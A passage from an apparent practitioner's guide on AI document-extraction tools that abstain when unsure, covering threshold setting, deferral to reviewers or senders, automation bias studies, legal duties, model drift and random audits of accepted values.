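Its staffing estimate is also hard to follow. Reviewing a flagged invoice takes about 45 seconds, and processing an invoice by hand takes about 120. For 100,000 invoices a year, reviewing 15% would take about 190 hours, and processing all of them by hand would take about 3,300. At eight hours a day over the paper's 220 working days, the reviews would take a tenth of one person's year, and manual processing would occupy just under two people full-time. Gosmar and Zenezini instead assign five full-time staff to the reviews and 20 to manual entry. They say these allocations include overhead beyond direct processing, but they do not explain why the difference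 is so large. Their projected staff reduction of about 70% does not follow from the measured times.

Gosmar is head of AI at Tesisquare, whose engineers helped build and deploy the tool, so the results are not independent. Jin and colleagues work for a bank that could use such a system, but their coverage figures come from public collections, not the bank's daily work. Before relying on any automation rate, a buyer should ask what share of documents nobody opened and how many errors a later check found among them.

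The tool also has to save at least as many hours as staff spend running it. Gosmar and Zenezini allow for two full-time staff for oversight and improvements. An office that handles a few dozen documents a day could spend more time checking samples and maintaining thresholds than it saves on typing.

### Recovering correct values that the tool withheld

Some needless abstention happens because a tool's confidence scores are too low. *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) describes a tool that extracts balances, minimum payments and dates from account statements. Its average confidence score was 0.781, but an audit found every extracted value it reviewed to be correct. The paper treats the low scores as useful caution, but when there are no errors to catch, withholding values for low scores adds checks without preventing mistakes. The office could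 correct this by setting the threshold from checked values, as long as the sample was large enough to show that errors were rare.

When the score is low for a better reason, the tool can look for more evidence before abstaining. In *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024) tested an early example, ReCoVERR, on questions about photographs. In one case, a model says with low confidence that a floor has two tile colors. ReCoVERR has a language model write related questions, such as what colors the tiles are, and the first model confidently answers "red and white". ReCoVERR keeps an answer as evidence only if the model is confident in it and it changes how likely the original claim is to be true. If the evidence supports the claim strongly enough, the system gives its original answer. Otherwise it abstains after a fixed number of rounds.

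With an error limit of 10%, ReCoVERR raised the coverage of a model called BLIP2 from 3.8% to 26.0%, but the model's error rate rose from 6.1% to 14.3%. The researchers tried five combinations of model and confidence measure. ReCoVERR exceeded the 10% limit in all five, and a 20% limit in one.

With the looser 20% limit, BLIP2 without ReCoVERR reached 24.1% coverage at an error rate of 14.9%, close to the 26.0% and 14.3% it reached with ReCoVERR. Lowering the threshold would therefore have achieved almost as much without any extra questions. LLaVA-1.5, a stronger model, seems to have gained more from ReCoVERR. Its coverage rose from 25.1% to 45.4%, while its error rate rose from 8.2% to 11.3%.

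In *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026), the model zooms in on parts of the image and returns those crops with its answer. A second, smaller model scores whether the answer is correct, whether the crops contain the relevant part of the image, and whether the answer agrees with the crops. The confidence score is a weighted sum of these three scores.

This second model was trained on one open model's answers to questions about photographs and financial documents, then used unchanged on answers from Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The table compares its coverage on Gemini 3 Pro's answers with that of a similar model trained to judge only whether the answer was correct. The ceilings are again calculated from the published accuracy.

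| Test | Error limit | Judging correctness only | SIEVES | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench, small details in photographs | 5% | 40.7% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| HR-Bench-8k, very large images | 1% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 91.0% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite, including diagrams and tables | 5% | 1.2% | 12.2% | 66.5% |
| VizWiz, photographs taken by blind people | 20% | 0.0% | 8.1% | 54.5% |
| AdVQA, deliberately difficult questions | 10% | 32.5% | 33.3% | 90.4% |

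SIEVES is better in every row, but on four of the five tests its coverage is still far below the ceiling. Rodriguez and Rohrbach acknowledge that coverage remains low under strict error limits. On diagrams and tables, the test most relevant to paperwork, the system would still send almost nine in ten questions to a person.

The coverage figures in the table also come from curves measured on the test questions, but an office has to set its threshold in advance. The researchers therefore ran a second comparison with thresholds chosen on other questions. They gave one point for a right answer, deducted two for a wrong one and gave nothing for abstaining. For o3, the average over the five tests was 12.2 points per 100 questions with SIEVES and 6.6 with the correctness-only model.

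Checking crops is also cheap. Averaged over the models tested, answering 100 questions and scoring the answers with SIEVES cost about $1.85, compared with $9.83 for asking each question five times and measuring agreement. On V* Bench with a 5% error limit, repeated answers still gave higher coverage, 59.4% compared with 42.6% for SIEVES. On HR-Bench-8k with a 1% error limit, coverage was 5.2% with SIEVES and zero with agreement alone. Using SIEVES scores to weight the five answers beat either method alone on both tests, but at the higher price.

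For documents, adding a second reading model may be the simplest way to raise coverage. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, merging Qwen's and Gemini's outputs barely changed the AUROC, but at a 10% error limit it raised coverage on the real invoices from 42.6% for Gemini alone to 49.4%. On the synthetic invoices, coverage reached 72.3%, above the 71.0% ceiling for Gemini alone. This was possible only because Qwen supplied some correct values where Gemini's were wrong, which lowered the base error rate.

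Whichever remedy an office chooses, it has to reset the threshold with the second look included. In the example of 1,000 fields, the tool accepts 800 with 16 errors. If a second look releases 60 of the 116 correct fields that the tool withheld and only 3 of the 84 wrong ones, the tool then accepts 863 fields with 19 errors. That error rate is 2.2%, above the 2% target, even though 95% of the released fields are correct.

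A second look also needs new information to be useful. Zooming in on the smudged fire rating only enlarges the same broken strokes, and asking more questions about them encourages more guesses. If the door's data sheet also gives the rating, the tool can compare the two documents. Otherwise, it should abstain.

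## Handing an abstained case to a person or back to the sender

When a tool abstains, the best choice to settle the value is whoever can repair the defect. For a messy handwritten date or a choice between two totals, that is a reviewer in the office. For a missing page or a digit partly lost in faxing, it is the sender or the issuing organization, such as a testing laboratory.

Choosing the wrong recipient causes delay. If a case with a missing page waits two days in a reviewer's queue, the sender learns two days late that the page is missing. A sender can also spend hours looking for a better copy of a page that a clerk could have read at a glance.

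### Learning to defer

The threshold rule sends an item to review when the tool is unsure, which makes sense only if the reviewer is likely to do better. Researchers call the more general problem learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that if only the number of errors matters, the best rule is to defer when

P(person is right | document) ≥ P(tool's best answer is right | document)

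An office can extend the rule to several recipients by adding costs. Let C be the cost of asking a recipient, including the delay, q the chance that the recipient supplies the right value, and E the cost of a wrong value:

expected cost = C + (1 − q) × E

The table gives invented figures for a handwritten date, where an error costs 100, and the smudged fire rating, where it costs 2,000.

| Choice | Cost of asking | Date: chance right | Date: expected cost | Rating: chance right | Rating: expected cost |
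|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the tool's value | 0 | 70% | 30 | 60% | 800 |
| Ask a reviewer | 2 | 97% | 5 | 60% | 802 |
| Ask the sender | 40 | 99% | 41 | 99% | 60 |

The date should go to a reviewer, and the rating should go back to the sender because the reviewer would also have to guess it.

Chains of models can fail in a similar way. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) explains that a rule based only on the first model's confidence can pass items to a second model that does worse on them, especially if the second model is a specialist. An office would make the same mistake if it sent a foreign certificate to a reviewer who knew only domestic ones.

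Mozannar and Sontag estimate how often a person is right from past cases that include both the person's answer and the correct one. An office can check a sample of its reviewers' decisions and tabulate the results by field and type of defect. Mozannar and Sontag also train the model and the deferral rule together, so the model can focus on cases the person tends to get wrong. An office may not be able to do this with a purchased tool, but it can still use its table to choose who receives each case.

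A tool can also pass an abstained case to a larger model. In *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) describe a system that passes a question from a small model to a large one and then, if necessary, to a person. It uses one threshold to decide when to try the larger model and others to decide when to abstain. They tested it on science and medical questions, where a larger model may have more relevant knowledge, but with a bad fax the larger model has only the same image to work from.

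The best choice can also depend on how busy the reviewers are. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add the cost of the extra waiting that each new case causes. If M is the cost of a review plus this waiting, the tool should defer when its chance of being right is below

1 − M/E

With an empty queue, M might be 2, which gives a threshold of 0.98 for a field with an error cost of 100. If a long queue raises M to 10, that threshold falls to 0.90. The fire rating's threshold falls only from 0.999 to 0.995, so a busy office would relax its checks mainly on the less important fields.

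Saketos and colleagues assume that experts never make mistakes. Their rule also minimizes total cost, so its error rate can exceed a fixed limit. An office that has promised an error rate of at most 2% has to test every threshold it might use on a busy day, including the lowest.

### What to include in the handover

A reviewer needs to know why the tool abstained, where on the page to look, and what question to answer. The handover should also list anything missing from the package and the values the tool read reliably, so that nobody retypes them. The deadline should be the date the case is due, and the queue should be sorted by that date. Otherwise a case that has already waited a week for a better scan may go to the back.

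The sample reports that Marques and colleagues published from the Portuguese home-improvement program include useful and less useful notes. One note lists three versions of the applicant's address and points out that the third has a different door number, so the reviewer can start checking immediately. Another asks for a manual check because a document is dated later than the application, but it gives neither date, so the reviewer has to look up both.

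Vague or mistaken notes can make reviewers distrust the tool. Some reviewers in the program lost confidence in it after seeing errors, even minor ones. Others with long experience estimated that it saved them up to 40% of their time.

### Whether to show the reviewer the tool's guess

The tool usually has a tentative value even when it abstains. Showing the reviewer this value may save time, but it may also anchor them, shifting their own reading toward the suggestion.

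Studies suggest that AI output can help people extract medical data. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) compared extraction by a Claude model, checked by a person, with extraction by people alone in six reviews of published medical research. Across 9,341 data items, the AI-assisted method was 91.0% accurate and the human-only method 89.0%. AI assistance also saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

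*A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* reports a pilot with two medical researchers. Seeing the AI's values raised their accuracy from 80% to 85% and cut the average time per task from 114 to 83 seconds. In *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)*, people reviewing eye patients' charts were 97% accurate with AI assistance and 82% without it.

But these people saw the tool's output for ordinary items, not only the ones it was unsure about. Withheld values are wrong much more often. In the earlier example of 1,000 fields, 42% of the withheld values were wrong, compared with 10% of all values.

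Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experts. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Very experienced radiologists rated correctly 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists did so 79.7% and 19.8% of the time, respectively.

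### What to tell people when a tool abstains

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested how messages from an AI affected people's judgements of items it had deferred. They asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs, divided among four conditions: no message, a message that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, or both messages. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half.

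People were correct 61.9% of the time when told only that the AI had deferred, compared with 58.4% when they saw neither the deferral message nor the AI's prediction. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the message made people concentrate harder. Showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over the conditions with and without the message.

Without the deferral message, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. If those effects also applied to document fields, showing the guess would help only when the share of correct guesses was above

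8.7 / (5.1 + 8.7) = 63%

In the 1,000-field example, only 58% of the withheld values were right. The 63% figure is not a general rule, because spotting a distant animal is very different from reading a date. An office can measure the same two effects on its own documents.

Telling people that the tool abstained can also have a downside. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat simulated hospital patients with severe breathing problems. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these, or none, and each condition had its own treatment.

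Every clinician began with three cases without AI. In six more cases, one group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the tool withheld the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and showed "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers the conditions for which the tool would withhold its prediction.

| Measure | No AI | Prediction shown | Tool abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
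| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

When the AI abstained instead of showing its mostly wrong predictions, unneeded treatments fell almost to the level without AI. But clinicians missed needed treatments about as often as when they saw those predictions. This may be because they read the abstention as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. Missed treatments rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and 2 points among those who had. The experienced group also included more physicians, so experience with AI may not explain the difference.

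The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue may explain part of the difference. Still, the result is a warning for document review, where a form may show eight values and leave two blank. *FlowExtract* (2026) argues for leaving doubtful values blank because people notice missing information more easily than wrong information. A blank is safer only if the reviewer has to deal with it, so the form should keep the case open until every blank field has a value or a status such as "cannot read".

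### Checking values from company reports

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment most like ordinary document review. The researchers showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and asked them whether a value "according to the AI" was right for each table. The researchers had written these values themselves. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category. When catching the error required applying the rules for what counts as a valid figure, they caught only 31%.

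Half the participants also had to type the correct value whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer values than the others and let more errors through, presumably because accepting was less work. They also rejected fewer correct values, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66%). Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% had no clear effect.

This experiment gave everyone a suggested value, so it can't show whether people would have done better without one. The participants were also online workers with no stake in the result. This may matter, because *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, when experts did tasks from their real jobs. Nine of the studies it collected found the bias and four did not.

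When the tool withholds a value, the safest design is probably to show the reviewer the image and the reason for abstaining, and to reveal the tool's guess only after the reviewer has entered a reading. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which asking people to decide first reduced over-reliance. If the two readings differ, the reviewer can look again. Typing a short field takes a few seconds, but for a long certificate number, the tool can fill in the characters it read reliably and leave gaps for the rest.

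### How handovers fail, and how to find the failures in the records

Some case-management systems can record a requirement only as "met" or "not met". If the tool abstains on an unreadable pay stub, the system may store "not met" and deny the application, or store "met" because no check failed. The office can find wrongful denials by searching the tool's log for denied cases where the decision was based on a field marked "found but unreadable", "not found" or "not examined" and nobody contacted the sender. It can find mistaken approvals by searching for approved cases with an open field that no reviewer filled in.

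Appeals provide another check. In the Portuguese program, the share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4% after the tool was introduced, and requests for clarification fell from 2.13 to 2.05 per application. Marques and colleagues suggest that reviewers were making fewer mistakes, but other changes over the same period could have contributed. An office could compare the rate of successful appeals in cases with and without an abstention. A much higher rate among the abstained cases would suggest that the system is treating doubt as a reason to deny an application.

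A system that receives the tool's output can also replace an abstention with a default value. A database that doesn't allow empty cells may store a zero or January 1, 1900, and a form may select the first item in a menu. If the first fire rating in the menu is 20 minutes, every abstained rating could be recorded as 20 minutes. One value will then be suspiciously common among the abstained fields, and those entries will have no page location or reviewer's name.

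Reviewers who approve everything are harder to detect, because high agreement can also mean that the tool is good. Marques and colleagues studied a second Portuguese program, which helps companies expand abroad, and compared AI summaries of applications with the reviewers' own. On a scale where 1 means the same, the average similarity was 0.77 for 50 applications reviewed without the tool and 0.99 for 11 reviewed with it. The researchers see this as a gain in consistency, but the numbers would look the same if reviewers had kept the AI's text.

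The tool's known error rate can help show whether reviewers are checking its guesses or simply accepting them. If 84 of 200 withheld values are wrong and reviewers who see the tool's guesses change only 4 values, at least 80 errors remain. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a more direct measure, which counts the cases where a person's first judgment was right but the system's wrong output changed it. An office can calculate this only if it saves the reviewer's first reading, which is another reason to ask for that reading before showing the guess.

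Abstention can also make some people wait longer than others. Suppose a tool abstains on 40% of faxed applications and 5% of uploaded ones, and each abstention adds ten days. The average extra wait is four days for people who fax and half a day for people who upload. If only a tenth of applicants use fax, the average over everyone is 0.85 days, and a reviewer who sees only that figure could miss the longer wait for people who fax.

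The office should therefore compare waiting times by how documents arrived, along with the share of applications it closes because the sender didn't reply. It can reduce the gap by keeping the original receipt date when a better copy arrives and by giving fax users another way to send documents.

### Legal duties

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. A review screen that takes one click to approve an output but ten to correct it would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

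The duty does not apply yet. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses listed in the Act, which include deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. A tool that checks invoices or fire-door submittals would generally not count as high-risk, and some tools that only do narrow preparatory work are exempt.

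The federal rules for SNAP, the US food assistance program, distinguish an incomplete application from a refusal to cooperate (7 CFR 273.2). An agency can deny an application for refusal to cooperate only if the household is able to cooperate and clearly shows that it will not. When proof is missing, the agency must tell the household what it needs, offer to help, and allow at least ten days before it can blame the household for the delay. A tool that automatically denied an application over an unreadable pay stub would skip these steps.

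### The messages for the fire door

The fire-door submittal has two open values, and the contractor is the best person to ask about both. The reviewer still has to approve the request, and can look at the smudged rating at the same time. Suppose the package arrived on Monday, October 12, 2026, and the review is due two weeks later. The reviewer receives this message:

> **Fire door, exit stairway: 2 of 10 values open**
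>
> The tool found the fire rating but could not read it, because the certificate came by fax and the strokes are broken. The attached image shows the line on page 1. Please enter the rating only if you can read it from the image. Otherwise choose "cannot read".
>
> The tool checked every page and did not find the air-leakage rate. The cover sheet lists an air-leakage report, but it is not in the package.
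>
> The tool reliably read the other eight values: manufacturer, model, width, height, core material, closer, latch and testing laboratory.
>
> The tool has made no finding on the fire rating, the air leakage or the door as a whole. Please check the attached request and send it to the contractor by 5 p.m. on Tuesday, October 13. The review is due on Monday, October 26.

The message leaves out the tool's two candidates, 45 and 90 minutes, until the reviewer has responded. It also leaves out the 90 minutes that the specification requires, because that number could anchor the reviewer just as easily. The contractor then receives this:

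> **We need two documents to finish reviewing your fire-door submittal.** The first is a clear copy of the fire-test certificate, because we cannot read the fire rating on the faxed copy. Please email the laboratory's original PDF or a new scan, since another fax may have the same problem. The second is the air-leakage report, which your cover sheet lists but we did not find in the package. Please send both by Tuesday, October 20. You do not need to resend the data sheet or the hardware list. We have not approved or rejected the door. If you cannot get a document by that date, or you think we already have it, please call the reviewer named below.

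The contractor isn't asked whether the rating is 90 minutes, since one who wants approval could just answer yes. When the new certificate arrives, the tool should check that it covers the same door model before reading the rating. If the contractor sends the same fax again, the reviewer should call the contractor or the laboratory, because another request would probably bring a copy with the same smudge.

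## Keeping the threshold valid as incoming documents change

An office sets its threshold using documents that people have already checked. If later documents differ from those, a change researchers call distribution shift, the same threshold can let through more errors. In Kotte's tests, 14 of the 16 thresholds applied to new datasets missed their target, and the confidence scores did not reveal these failures.

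### New forms, scanners and senders

Suppose the laboratory that tested the fire door redesigns its certificate and prints the frame's rating above the door's. The tool takes the first number after "Rating", so it returns the frame's rating instead of the door's. The score stays high because the page is sharp, the OCR text contains the number, and a second model may return the same number.

A new scanner can add errors to the image. If its software sharpens faint characters or swaps them for similar ones, as the Xerox machines did, confidence scores may rise even as the digits become less accurate. Poorer input also doesn't reliably lower these scores. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that Gemini's confidence changed only modestly when the researchers removed two-thirds of a video's frames.

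New senders may follow different conventions. Suppose a US insurer starts taking claims from Britain, where people write the day before the month. The tool reads 03/04/2026 as March 4, but the claimant meant April 3. When the day is above 12, the tool's reading has an impossible month, and a format check catches it. The other 144 dates in the year pass the check, and 12 of them, such as April 4, read the same in both formats. The tool would misread the remaining 132, or 36% of the year's dates, without flagging them, even though every character is legible.

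The overall error rate can also rise because the mix of documents changes, even if the tool handles each kind as well as before. If 1% of the values accepted from uploads and 6% of those accepted from faxes are wrong, the overall rate is 1.5% when faxes supply 10% of accepted values and 3% when they supply 40%.

### A new model behind the same interface

Many tools send each page to a model that another company runs, requesting it by name. If the company changes the model behind that name, the extracted values and the meaning of the scores can change. For example, a new model might give higher token probabilities to every value, so a threshold of 0.98 would accept values it used to stop.

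Some model names are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer model. Google Cloud's *model versions* describes aliases that switch automatically to the latest stable Gemini model. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found that all nine providers they examined offered names with a date or version number, but only two published a central list showing which version each alias currently meant. Using a dated name helps but isn't a complete safeguard, because providers can also change hidden instructions, safety filters or the routing of requests without changing the model's name.

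An office can at least see when a model is retired. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Vu_Thanh_Tung asked what would happen to a system that depended on that preview model. According to the reply, Google gives at least two weeks' notice before ending a preview model, after which requests to the old name fail with an error. Two weeks is a short time to reset a threshold unless the office already has a set of checked documents.

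Outsiders can sometimes detect unannounced changes to a model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour and recorded the probabilities of the first token of each reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so the researchers compared the average over 24 requests with the average over the next 24. In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes on 29 services, none of which were among the 19 from OpenAI. No provider confirmed a specific change. Two did not reply, and two others declined to give details.

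At GPT-4.1's prices, checking one service this way costs about 14 cents a year. The method needs token probabilities, but only 23% of the services that responded on OpenRouter, a large gateway to such models, supplied them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the model's text output and reports trying it on 131 services. Either method can warn that the model may have changed, but neither can show whether it now reads documents worse.

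The office needs a fixed set of checked documents to run through the old and new versions of the tool. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends automatically blocking any update that fails such a test. It cites GPT-4 as an example of a model that changed without a new version, because the share of its code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the underlying study compared explicitly different versions. The fall is still a good reason to test upgrades, but it isn't evidence that a model changed without a new version.

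*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure for comparing versions:

D = share of items for which the two versions give different outcomes

If 40 of 1,000 fields move from accepted to withheld or the reverse, D is 4%. D does not count a fire rating that changes from 45 to 90 when both versions accept it, so the office also has to compare the values with the correct ones. *RADE* recommends adding a fresh set of changed inputs to each test, since the fixed set won't contain this month's new forms.

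### How VERDICT's scores failed on unfamiliar forms

VERDICT, a system by Harikrishnan P M and colleagues, shows in detail what happens to confidence scores on new documents. Gemini 3 Flash first extracts the values. A small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, then receives the page with all the extracted values and draws a box around the place each value came from, which the researchers call its evidence. Because a correct value can have a wrong box and vice versa, a separate small network gives each field one score for whether the value is correct and another for whether the box is in the right place.

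The scoring network draws on several signals:

- The probabilities of the tokens that make up the box's coordinates.
- The locating model's internal states as it wrote those coordinates, along with its visual features for the boxed area.
- An OCR check of whether the text inside the box matches the value, and of how many places in the document contain that value.

The researchers trained the locating model on 10,500 documents and the scoring network on 75,469 fields from other documents, all drawn from two collections of business documents. They then tested the system on new documents from the same collections and on two sets of forms not used in training: notices from large shareholders (FormNLU) and registration forms for foreign agents (VRDU). These are the AUROCs with the trained locating model.

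| Signals | Values: familiar / notices / registrations | Evidence: familiar / notices / registrations |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.793 / 0.531 / 0.699 | 0.759 / 0.644 / 0.714 |
| Token probabilities and OCR check | 0.906 / 0.614 / 0.769 | 0.797 / 0.778 / 0.765 |
| Token probabilities and internal states | 0.924 / 0.591 / 0.814 | 0.861 / 0.598 / 0.697 |
| All signals | 0.940 / 0.611 / 0.783 | 0.867 / 0.636 / 0.739 |

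Using all the signals gave the best results on familiar documents. On the new forms, the evidence scores were better without the internal states, because the pattern learned from those states no longer applied. A simple model trained on familiar documents to recognize wrong boxes from the internal states had an AUROC of 0.493 on the notices, no better than chance. A model trained on some of the notices and tested on the rest reached 0.911 with the same states, so the states still carried information about wrong boxes, but in a different pattern.

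For the OCR check, the same comparison gave 0.797 and 0.799, so it worked almost as well on the notices without retraining. That makes sense, because a value matching the text in its box means much the same on an invoice as on a notice. Harikrishnan P M and colleagues caution that they have not shown that the changed pattern made the scores fail. Internal states still helped score values on the registration forms.

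The next table shows what an office would have experienced if it had kept a threshold of 0.90 for both scores.

| Documents | Values correct before any abstention | Values accepted | Accepted values wrong | Boxes accepted | Accepted boxes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 60.0% | 45% | 5.5% | 67% | 4.1% |
| Shareholder notices | 77.2% | 34% | 18.1% | 54% | 33.2% |
| Registration forms | 86.4% | 16% | 2.3% | 23% | 25.5% |

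Gemini extracted more values correctly from the notices than from the familiar documents, yet the error rate among accepted values more than tripled. Coverage fell from 45% to 34%, which an office could easily attribute to a batch of poor scans. On the registration forms, few accepted values were wrong, but the tool withheld most of the correct ones. The same system can therefore become too lenient on one new form and too strict on another.

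Raising a threshold reduces errors among accepted items only if the score still ranks correct items above wrong ones. A stricter threshold would not have helped with the notices. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.90 cut the share of values accepted from 74% to 34%, but the error rate among accepted values stayed between 16.5% and 18.3%. For the boxes, the error rate among those accepted rose slightly, from 31.6% to 33.2%.

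### Why precision needs coverage beside it

VERDICT's AUROC of 0.980, mentioned earlier, was for evidence scores on the notices before the researchers trained the locating model. After training, the AUROC was only 0.636, but at a threshold of 0.50 the system accepted more boxes and a smaller share of them were wrong. Before training, it accepted about 1% of the boxes, and 36% of those were wrong. After training, it accepted 77%, and 32% of those were wrong.

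Precision, the share of accepted items that are correct, can mislead in the same way. On the registration forms, 99.8% of the values the untrained version accepted at a threshold of 0.90 were correct, but it accepted only 10% of all values. A buyer who saw only the precision figure would not know that people still had to review the other 90%.

### What 120 labeled fields repaired

The researchers then trained the scoring network further on a small set of fields from the new forms, with known answers. Training on 117 fields from ten notices raised the evidence AUROC from 0.641 to 0.905, and training on 124 fields from 50 registration forms raised it from 0.675 to 0.829. The starting figures differ from those in the first table because the researchers measured them on documents set aside for this test.

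Retraining raised the value scores' AUROC from 0.605 to 0.799 on the notices but lowered it from 0.841 to 0.745 on the registration forms, where using 358 labeled fields brought it back up only to 0.769. An office should therefore compare the retrained score with the old one on documents used for neither, and keep the old one if its AUROC is higher.

Harikrishnan P M and colleagues work for the company Quantiphi and tested their own system, VERDICT, although they used public collections and published its failures. They tried two extraction models but only one family of locating models. Invented values were too rare in the tests to study, so the results don't show whether VERDICT would catch a guess at a smudged fire rating. They conclude that thresholds don't transfer to new datasets. Rodriguez and Rohrbach found that their SIEVES scores ranked answers usefully on several new datasets, but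 they likewise say that their test of an unchanged threshold does not show that it controls the error rate.

### The errors that nobody sees

People normally review only the values that the tool withholds. Suppose a tool accepts 8,000 of 10,000 values a month, and 80 of those (1%) are wrong. A redesigned certificate then raises the number of wrong values to 400 (5%). Reviewers still see about 2,000 withheld values and correct about as many as before, so their corrections don't reveal the extra 320 errors. Retraining the score on those corrections may not help, because they include no wrong values that scored high enough to be accepted.

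The mathematical model in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people can know whether a decision was wrong only if someone audits it. The researchers therefore send a person every low-scoring item and a random share of the high-scoring ones.

The sample has to be random. Auditors are tempted to pick values that look suspicious, but *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) notes that audits aimed at particular items distort the estimates even before anything changes. An office can still check some groups more heavily if it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose it accepts 1,000 values from faxes and checks 200, finding 10 errors, and accepts 9,000 from uploads and checks 180, finding 2. Pooling the checks gives 12 errors in 380, or 3.2%. But each fax checked stands for 5 and each upload for 50, so the better estimate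 is

(10 × 5 + 2 × 50) / 10,000 = 1.5%

### How many accepted values to audit

Suppose people check 300 randomly chosen accepted values and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)^300. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

The audit indicates with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of values checked.

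Even a good tool will often have errors in a sample of 300 values. If its true error rate is 0.5%, the chance of finding no errors is only 22%. One error in 300 supports a rate below about 1.6%, and two errors support a rate below about 2.1%.

Because errors cluster within documents, the office should draw the 300 values from the full list accepted that month rather than check every field in 30 documents. At 45 seconds each, checking 300 values takes 3.75 hours a month, or about 11 minutes per working day. Spreading the checks over the month catches sudden failures sooner. If the error rate jumped to 10%, an auditor checking 15 values a day would have a 79% chance of finding at least one error on the first day.

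Like reviewers, auditors should read the page before they see the tool's value. If the tool accepts any fire ratings, those ratings need their own audit sample as well as their own calibration sample.

### Letting audit results move the threshold

Gibbs and colleagues also give a rule that adjusts the threshold after every item. Their main version limits the share of all the tool's errors that escape an audit. A variant closer to an office's needs limits the share of all items that end up wrong. Let α be that limit, γ the chance of auditing an accepted item, and η a step size. The rule is

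- after an audit finds a wrong accepted value, raise the threshold by η × ((1 − γ)/γ − α)
- after any other item, lower it by η × α

With α = 1%, γ = 5% and η = 0.001, each error found raises the threshold by about 0.019, and every other item lowers it by 0.00001. One error found in every 1,900 items or so keeps the threshold where it is. The increase is large because each error found in a 5% sample stands for about 19 more in the items nobody checked.

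The method's guarantee holds however the documents change, as long as the auditors never make mistakes. But it covers a long-run average and takes effect slowly. After T items, the expected error rate is at most

α + (1/η + 1/γ) / T

In the example, the second term is 1,020/T, so the bound is about 2% after 100,000 items and 1.1% after a million. The researchers tested their main methods on safety screening, text annotation and data labeling, but not on document extraction. Error rates in those tests were mostly close to the target. An office with a few thousand values a month would probably do better with a fixed threshold and a monthly audit.

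### What to log and what should raise an alarm

For every value, the tool should log the score, the threshold, whether it accepted the value, and where on the page the value came from. It should also log the form version, how the document arrived, the scanner, and the exact versions of the model and its instructions. For audited values, the office should add the audit result and the chance that the audit would pick that value.

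Rabanser and Papernot recommend statistical tests that compare recent inputs with the calibration sample. These tests need no human checks. But like most alarms of this kind, they can show only that the documents have changed, so the office still has to find out whether errors have increased.

| Alarm | Possible cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A new form version or sender | Values in new places, or other conventions | Have people check the first 50 to 100 documents in full |
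| A field's abstention rate doubles | Poor scans or a redesigned form | Look at 20 recent examples |
| A field's abstention rate halves | A new model, or software that sharpens images | Audit more of the accepted values |
| One value suddenly becomes common | The tool is reading printed text or a default | Compare those values with the page images |
| The provider announces or seems to have made a model change | New values and scores | Run the fixed set and a recent set of checked documents |
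| The audit finds too many errors | Any of these causes | Raise the threshold or stop accepting |

A fall in abstention is easy to mistake for good news, especially when it shortens the review queue.

### When to raise the threshold and when to stop

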